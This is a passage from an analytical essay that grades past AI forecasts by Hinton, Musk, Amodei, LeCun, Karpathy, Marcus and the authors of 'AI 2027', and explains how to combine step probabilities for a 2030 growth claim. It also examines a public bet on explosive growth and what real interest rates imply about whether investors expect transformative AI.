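| Andrej Karpathy | 2025 | Agents need a decade to work like employees | About 2035 | "Feels like" |

None of the eight gave a percentage, so a scorer has to choose one, and the choice affects the score. If "completely obvious" means 99%, Hinton's Brier penalty for a miss is about one and a half times as large as it would be at 80%.

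The check also has to include forecasts that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed forecast from each of 23 people, and all but one of them expected AI too soon. A deadline for an AI achievement passes unmet only when the forecast was too early, so the list doesn't show that people nearly always expect AI too soon. Such a list could never include the researchers who expected AI to prove top-journal theorems in 2066, a forecast that was 40 years too late.

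The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, graded its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found that 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, a score of 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Nobody can tell whether 57% is good without probabilities for the forecasts, since anyone can score 100% by predicting only events that were very likely to happen.

It also helps to separate forecasts that came true late from forecasts that were wrong. Both can do equal harm to someone planning for 2030. But a forecaster whose prediction came true late understood what the technology could do and misjudged the speed, so it may be better to assume a later date for that person's next forecast than to dismiss it.

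### Simon, Hinton and Musk

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forty-one years after that deadline, they still can't. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, but not until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

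Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". Retellings often leave out the longer estimate. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists (Gans), and one has held up better than the other.

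The prediction about reading images did not come true on time. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested Google's model on difficult cases. It got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. On a revised version of the test with 200 cases, the best model was almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But when the scoring penalized confident mistakes, radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model got 758.

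The advice was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years and that they are in short supply. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster, which has increased demand for it.

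Hinton acknowledged in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, and said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). That is fair for image reading, but so far he has been wrong about the direction of employment. The mistake may also have done harm. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

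Musk has missed several deadlines for self-driving cars. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. At a Tesla event in April 2019, he predicted over a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025, in Austin, with a small fleet and an employee in each car to monitor it. He was right about what cars could learn to do, as Waymo's half a million driverless rides a week show. But his dates have repeatedly been too early, which is a good reason to add several years to them.

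His AGI forecast has had similar problems. In April 2024, he told Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might arrive by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. AI has now arguably reached that level in mathematics. But the best model still falls short of a human professional on most freelance projects, so the forecast fails if "smarter" includes being better at ordinary work.

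### Whether AI writes 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all code. He raised the 12-month claim only as a possibility, though readers often take it to be as firm as the first. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. That week Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, presented the forecast as one that "could kill thousands of jobs".

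Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used that reading seven months later. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have come close if scripts that people run once and discard were also counted. Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams".

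Around the same time, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F.

AI's share of Anthropic's code was over 90% in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If Redwood's estimate was right, Amodei's own company passed 90% between one month and a year after his deadline. There is no good measurement for the world's code. The technology blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, but decided that 90% of the lines written that day might well have come from AI (Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026)).

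Redwood interprets Amodei's original forecast as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.42. Redwood's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, estimates that he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei. One bit means giving twice the probability to what happened, so this modest victory would have required him to put the chance of failure at a little over 70%, compared with Amodei's implied 35%.

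The percentage of code written by AI is also a poor measure of automation, because it can rise without engineers writing any less by hand. The filing reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and AI wrote the rest, AI's share would be at least 44/45, or about 98%. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (October 2026) noted a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

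### LeCun, Karpathy and Marcus

Skeptics' predictions should be judged the same way. In January 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions.

LeCun's defenders can say that answering in words is different from understanding the physical world, and that he may still be right that text alone won't lead to human-level AI. But he chose the example himself, and his prediction about it was wrong. Claims that AI will "never" do something are risky because they can't be confirmed by waiting, and a single success is enough to refute them.

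Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, is harder to judge. In October 2025 he said of agents that "they just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He was still writing about 80% of his code by hand in November, but agents were writing 80% of it in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, 2026). By February he thought that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

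By that account, Karpathy's description of agents in October was correct when he gave it, but he missed how soon coding would change. His ten-year forecast, however, was about agents that a company could employ like an intern, which would use a computer reliably and remember what people tell them. None of the six models that Hong tried this autumn met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so that forecast is still open, though it looks less likely to be right than it did. Karpathy had told Patel that the ten-year figure was an intuition from about 15 years in the field, and he deserves credit for changing his mind so publicly.

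Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, published an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out eight months later. The title now looks wrong, but the essay gives no date or measure for testing the claim, and he has made better forecasts since.

In May 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AI in 2029 would not manage three of five tasks: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. AI that can produce a checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis should manage the last task well before 2029. The film, novel and code tasks also look possible by then, but the cooking task still looks unlikely.

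His list of predictions for 2025 did better. He predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that companies would endlessly hype agents that were far from reliable. *AI 2027* forecasts far greater advances in AI than he does, but it also predicted unreliable agents for 2025. Both were broadly right, so this result doesn't favor either view of 2030.

### Grading "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness"

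*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers to check in detail, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did in February 2026. For each measure, they compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion. The scenario had predicted about two months, so the actual pace was roughly a third of the predicted one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, which is a conflict of interest. But they published their spreadsheet, and their headline figure of about 65% is harsher than the 75% that a simple average of the 15 predictions gives. They averaged by category because seven of the predictions are about computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had released with the scenario. METR's time horizons at 80% success have kept up with the curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo say their model should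 have produced, but have grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which is the one the forecast should be judged by.

They found most of the scenario's descriptive predictions on track, though they admit that one passage was already true when they wrote it. They were wrong about the race between companies. The scenario gave the leading company an advantage of three to nine months, but they now estimate it at zero to two months.

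Kokotajlo's reputation also rests on a 2021 post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that a reader might take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That is high praise for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

A pace of 65% means that events take about 1.5 times as long as predicted. The same calculation works for individual forecasters.

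| Forecast | Time predicted | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: any work a man can do | 20 years | 61 years so far | Over 3 |
| Newell and Simon: chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Musk: paid rides in Tesla robotaxis | 1.7 years | 6.2 years | 3.6 |
| Hinton: reading images | 5 years | About 10 years or more | 2 or more |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 months | 7 to 18 months | 1.2 to 3 |

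If someone predicts AGI for the end of 2028, a ratio of 1.5 moves the date to the end of 2029, and a ratio of 3.9 moves it to late 2034. These ratios are probably too high for a typical forecast, since people remember bold predictions partly because they failed. LeCun's example would need the opposite correction.

Several outsiders have graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Claude check its main claims and Google's Gemini challenge the results. Claude's maker, Anthropic, has an interest in how fast people think AI is moving. The clearest miss in that evaluation was a forecast that yearly AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026, because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. One reader objected that it was only March and the deadline had not passed. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion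 by August, but OpenAI alone was still at about $50 billion in November, so the verdict depends on whether the forecast was about one company or several.

In a scorecard that borrows the essay's title, Edison (2026) rated three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Edison listed the evidence that would change each verdict and disclosed that AI had probably written over 30% of the post.

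Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, judged that eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight about politics and the economy had failed. Each grader chose which claims to count, so the totals mean little. The difference between the two categories is more informative. It suggests that he was much better at extending measured trends than at foreseeing how governments would respond, and a forecast of social upheaval by 2030 requires both skills.

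No one can yet score the central claims of either work, since 2027 hasn't begun. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. In November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If it happens, the evidence will favor Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't, the evidence will favor Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6.

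### Confidence and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of whether confident experts are accurate. Over 20 years he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically rated three possible outcomes, such as low, middling or high growth.

Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these predictions score no better than always saying 50%. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not, according to Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019).

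A listener who knows nothing else about a forecaster might therefore interpret "certain" as roughly 75% and "impossible" as roughly 15%. Those figures come from political questions, usually with three possible answers, and would be too high for a claim as specific as a million robotaxis within two years.

Tetlock divides his experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were more accurate and readier to change their minds, but simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue still beat the experts. In AI, a hedgehog might believe that more computing power solves everything, or that neural networks can never reason. Karpathy's reversal showed a fox's readiness to change his mind.

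In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. Experts' dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the year they were made.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. In Armstrong's corrected analysis, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for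 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI presumably already expect it sooner.

The finding about dates still holds, but it doesn't count against today's predictions of AGI within two to five years, which are much shorter than the timelines forecasters used to give. Armstrong and Sotala's warning about missing ideas is more relevant. They thought people could predict steady work fairly well but not insight, and gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight nobody could date. In 2012 they saw no sign that a proof was close, and one came 14 years later.

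### What incentives can and can't show

AI company leaders need investors, customers and staff who believe that AI will soon be very valuable. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI. These interests are reasons to give their statements less weight, but don't make them false.

Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is true, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A listener who hears the announcement should multiply the odds that AGI is near by 1.5, which raises an estimate of 30% to about 39%. If the executive is equally likely to make the announcement in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30%. The listener should lower it only if the executive is less likely to make the announcement when AGI is near than when it isn't.

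Critics have interests too. Tetlock says that experts who want media attention do best by being strident, which applies to those who predict collapse as much as to those who predict abundance. Marcus has books and a newsletter that depend on his reputation as a skeptic, and LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company built on a rival approach to AI. One of the people who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI can't replace radiologists runs a company that sells AI tools to radiologists.

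Guesses about forecasters' motives can also be wrong. One popular theory held that AI researchers predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 22% of the 55 predictions Armstrong and Sotala tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A more useful test is how much a false statement would hurt the speaker. Redwood puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks about code but believes specific claims in Anthropic's published model documentation, because more people check those claims. By the same reasoning, the 90% figure in a securities filing deserves more trust than the words "absolutely true" in an interview. Admissions that go against a person's earlier position, such as Gruber's and Karpathy's, also deserve extra weight.

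Grading forecasts harshly can discourage leaders from making specific ones, since a vague claim that AI "could" change everything can't be proven wrong. Redwood's author worried that the criticism of Amodei's forecast would have this effect, and promised to try to praise company leaders who make meaningful short-term predictions.

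## Putting the steps together into one probability

A forecaster's good record at predicting benchmarks is weak evidence that they are right about the economy in 2030. Listing what has to happen for a prediction to come true is more helpful. Growth above 10% by 2030 requires AI that can do most cognitive work, firms that use it widely, and an economy that turns this use into much more output. All three happening together is less likely than any one of them, and usually much less likely.

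### Multiplying the steps

Let C stand for AI becoming capable enough in time, D for wide deployment, and G for US growth above 10% in at least one year up to 2030. Then

P(C, D and G) = P(C) × P(D | C) × P(G | C and D)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | C) is the chance that firms deploy AI widely if it has become capable enough. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for the three steps, the product is 0.10. In 100 imagined futures, AI becomes capable enough in 50, firms deploy it widely in 20 of those 50, and growth passes 10% in 10 of those 20.

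The first step should use the chance that AGI arrives by about 2028, because firms need some time to use it before 2030. The chance that it arrives by 2030 is too high a number for this step.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that decision-makers study the assumptions behind forecasts before averaging them. This seems right, because they couldn't use the average of a forecast of AGI in 2028 and a forecast of ordinary growth to estimate either when AGI will arrive or how fast the economy will grow.

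Small disagreements also multiply. Someone who assigns the steps probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.3 gets 2%, and someone who assigns them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 gets 29%. None of the six inputs is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of 13.

### What "inevitable" requires

To be 95% sure of growth above 10%, a forecaster needs about 98% at each of the three steps, because 0.983³ = 0.95.

| Overall probability | Needed at each of three steps | Needed at each of five steps |
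|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 87% |
| 80% | 93% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The combined probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step. If wide deployment has an 80% chance given the capability, the whole chain has at most an 80% chance, even if AGI is certain. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable therefore has to defend every step, since one doubtful step is enough to undermine the claim. A war over Taiwan or a deliberate slowdown could account for the whole 5% chance that the first step fails.

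Calling a change "inevitable" is appealing partly because it leaves out the date. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens is 96% within 20 years (1 − 0.85²⁰), but 48% within the four years to the end of 2030. So a person can be almost sure that AI will transform the economy eventually and still think the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 is about 50%.

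### Claims that are easier to satisfy

"AI will bring a large change of some kind by 2030" is a much safer prediction. Mass layoffs in offices would satisfy it, and so would a run of major scientific discoveries, a political upheaval over AI or a disastrous cyberattack. If each of these four had a 25% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

The chance that at least one of the four happens would be 25% if they all happened in the same futures, and 100% if no two could happen together. It is presumably somewhere in between, since a very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

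The word "or" can also make a precisely worded bet easier to win. Matthew Barnett, who expects AGI to speed up growth enormously, bet Ted Sanders that before 2043 either the world's real output or its energy consumption would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*.

A claim this loose may come true without any further progress. Mathematicians could fairly say that a large change of some kind came to their field in the autumn of 2026. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute expects US growth to average 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That would also be a large change by the standards of recent decades, though far below 10%.

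Still, the loose claim becomes demanding again if it requires life as a whole to look different. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found roughly four in five people in every group thought the world at the end of 2030 would not be very different from today's. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. The same people could consistently expect a large change in programming or mathematics. A speaker can mislead an audience by defending the loose claim, which might deserve 70%, if listeners come away believing the stricter one, which might deserve 10%.

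### Steps that move together, and steps that multiply too easily

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer unless each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be easy to apply to any kind of work.

| | If AI is easy to apply | If it is hard to apply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough in time | 90% | 10% | 50% |
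| Widely deployed | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth above 10% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| All three | 57.6% | 0.2% | 28.9% |

Within each column, the steps are independent. Multiplying the three averages gives 11%, but the correct answer is 29%. The averages are too low for the later steps because AI that has become capable is probably the kind that is easy to apply. The correct calculation in this example multiplies the average chance of capability by the chance of deployment given capability (74%) and the chance of growth given both (78%).

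A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, by imagining that it is 2029 and AI can do almost any office job, then asking what else is likely to be true. In that world, investment has probably kept growing, and there has probably been no war over Taiwan. But voters who have watched AI outperform them might demand restrictions, so a faster advance in capability could lower the chance of wide deployment.

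Splitting an argument into many steps also lowers the final probability, because few people are willing to give any step 98%. A forecaster who divides deployment into ten stages and gives each 80%, which looks generous, ends up with 11%. With five stages, the result would be 33%. Moll and Imas list five assumptions for double-digit growth, and multiplying them at 60% each would give 8%. They don't do this calculation themselves and say they aren't making a forecast, which is wise given how much the assumptions overlap.

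People who write scenarios often make the opposite mistake. Each added detail makes a story of the next four years less likely but easier to picture, and readers tend to take that ease as a sign that the story is likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A month-by-month account of how AI automates research can be an excellent way to check whether the steps fit together, but its vividness is not evidence that they will happen.

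Growth could also exceed 10% even if one of the earlier steps fails. For example, robots could spread much faster than expected while AI remains poor at office work. The full formula adds the probability of such futures. In the first example, an earlier step fails in 80 futures. If the chance of growth above 10% in those futures is 1%, they add 0.8 percentage points, which raises the total from 10% to 10.8%.

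A rebound from a slump is a more ordinary way for growth to exceed 10%. US output was about 12% higher in the second quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, but only because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy in 2020. A forecast of "growth above 10%" would have come true that quarter even though people weren't much richer than in 2019. The forecast needs a rule that excludes rebounds, such as measuring growth from the previous peak.

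### Todd's three paths

Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, puts rough numbers on whole paths and doesn't multiply steps.

| Path | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI that can transform the world arrives within a few years | 40% |
| Medium | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but such AI still arrives before 2036 | 30% |
| Others | Mostly a long path, on which AI remains poor at long, ill-defined work | 30% |

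On the medium path, Todd expects an automated coder in the early 2030s. AI better than human experts could follow a year later, or take three to ten years. The long path brings a lot of automation, but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. He thinks the company leaders are too optimistic, and that anyone who gives AGI before 2030 less than a 10% chance is clearly overconfident.

He also warns that his numbers "can easily move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day", so his 40% for the fast path could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. That is a reason not to quote the 40% as though it were a measurement. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who always says 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. One who says 15% on half of the days and 65% on the other half has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%. When an estimate moves that much without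 any news, it makes sense to record answers on several days and average them.

The 40% also applies only "absent a major pause". If there were a 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule out the fast path, the figure would fall to 32%.

Todd's 32% covers capability and, to some extent, deployment, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast of growth. He describes the fast path as what follows from extending revenue trends, expecting some self-improvement and being "relatively optimistic about deployment". Multiplying 32% by the invented probabilities of 0.4 for deployment and 0.5 for growth gives 6%. If wide deployment is already part of the fast path, that calculation counts the doubt about deployment twice, and multiplying by 0.5 alone gives 16%. Combining other people's probabilities therefore requires finding out which steps they already include.

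### The bet on 15% growth

Both sides of a bet at least have to say exactly what they mean. Ben Moll proposed one on the social network X on August 14, 2026, and published the agreed terms as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The terms cover three separate bets, each at four-to-one odds.

| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
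| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins the bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak as the baseline keeps a rebound from a slump from counting as growth. The bet uses Bureau of Economic Analysis figures and counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. The stakes rise with consumer prices.

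The bet may have grown since. EconoTimes' November roundup, which relies on the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll is risking $80,000 against $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. If Patel matched MacAskill's $10,000, that would explain the doubling, but Moll's August document lists only the smaller sums and doesn't mention Patel or Hanson.

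The odds are the same in either version. If p is the chance of fast growth, the larger bet breaks even for both sides when

80,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20%. Taken at face value, MacAskill thinks the chance is above 20% and Moll thinks it is below. MacAskill could consider such growth quite unlikely, at 30% say, and still be glad to take the bet. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth reaches about 15% a year by 2030, only gets to around the level he needs.

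Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers both sides sincere. They probably are, but the stakes can still be a poor measure of what they believe. Money is worth less to people who have more of it, and the fast-growth side gets paid only if the world has become much richer. If a dollar is worth half as much to MacAskill in that world, he needs a probability of 33%, not 20%, to break even. Moll would also be paying in dollars that are worth less to him, so by the same reasoning he could accept the bet while believing that the chance was as high as 33%. Caplan made the same point when he subtitled his own bet against explosive growth "I really hope I lose!"

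If MacAskill wins, Moll has to donate the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. After an explosion in growth, that donation might be worth more than it is today, or it might come too late to do any good.

People also bet for reasons that have little to do with the odds. Someone who owns a lot of AI shares can bet against fast growth as insurance, and a public bet brings attention whoever wins. Nobody has put money aside for the Moll bet, so each side also has to trust the other to pay in 2034. When Caplan bet the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky at stakes of five to one, a reader of Bet On It asked whether Karnofsky put his chance of winning between one in six and one in two, or whether something other than the odds had set the stakes.

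The 20% also isn't a forecast of growth above 10% by 2030, because the bet has a higher threshold, which makes it harder to win, and a deadline three years later, which makes it easier. A handful of people agreed on the odds in two days, so the figure is weaker evidence than a price set by thousands of traders.

### What interest rates imply

The bond market does have that many traders, and far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that its prices should show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases borrowers would have to offer higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth raises future profits but also makes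 investors discount them more heavily.

The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, and it also rises with the risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, and is unrelated to the σ for substitution between tasks. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

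Chow and colleagues found some support for this in data from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real rates have tended to come before higher growth. When they first made the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates are no longer low. The US government sells bonds that pay a fixed return on top of inflation, and the ten-year bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In August, the 30-year bonds sold at a yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, up from 2.58% the previous December.

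That is roughly what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2% a year. To see how much room it leaves for explosive growth, suppose consumption per person grows 2% a year until the end of 2030, and then either continues at 2% or jumps to 10% or 30% a year. With the same ρ and σ, the ten-year real rate should be as follows.

| Chance of the jump | If growth jumps to 10% | If growth jumps to 30% |
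|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 17.4% |

On this model, investors can't be close to certain of an explosion in the early 2030s. But the model isn't precise enough to distinguish a small chance from none, because nobody knows ρ to within a percentage point. If ρ is 0 rather than 1%, a rate of 2.95% implies a 24% chance of the jump to 10%.

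The rise in rates during 2026 doesn't settle the question either. It was mostly a rise in real rates (Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026)), so higher expected inflation can't explain much of it. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by the government and companies. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models, and in all three, much of the increase came from investors expecting higher short-term rates (EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026)). AI could be part of the cause even if nobody expects explosive growth, because some of the companies borrowing are building data centers.

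There are also good reasons to doubt the formula. Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming, and AI makes the future more uncertain. People might also keep saving if AI brings new products worth waiting for, or if they care about keeping up with their neighbors. Chow and colleagues acknowledge all three exceptions. In a June 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, expected long-term growth reaches about 7% a year, but with so much risk that the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. If that model is right, investors could be very optimistic about growth without it showing in today's rates.

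The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the gains. People who own shares in AI companies may become very rich while everyone else fears for their wages and buys safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found strong upward pressure on rates because households raced to build up wealth before AI arrived. Both results follow from reasonable assumptions, so it is still unclear whether expectations of AI would raise or lower rates.

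The best direct evidence is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of US bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the simple argument were right, an impressive new model should have raised them. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

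Under the standard model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance seem slightly less likely. Both are odd reactions to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving the government's finances, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

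Their result suggests that investors take AI seriously, and it badly weakens the argument that modest interest rates show disbelief in AGI. Interest rates are still some evidence against a near-certain explosion, because the standard model would then put them at 7.5% or more, and few of the alternative models were designed for a 95% chance of one. They are hardly any evidence against a 10 or 20% chance.
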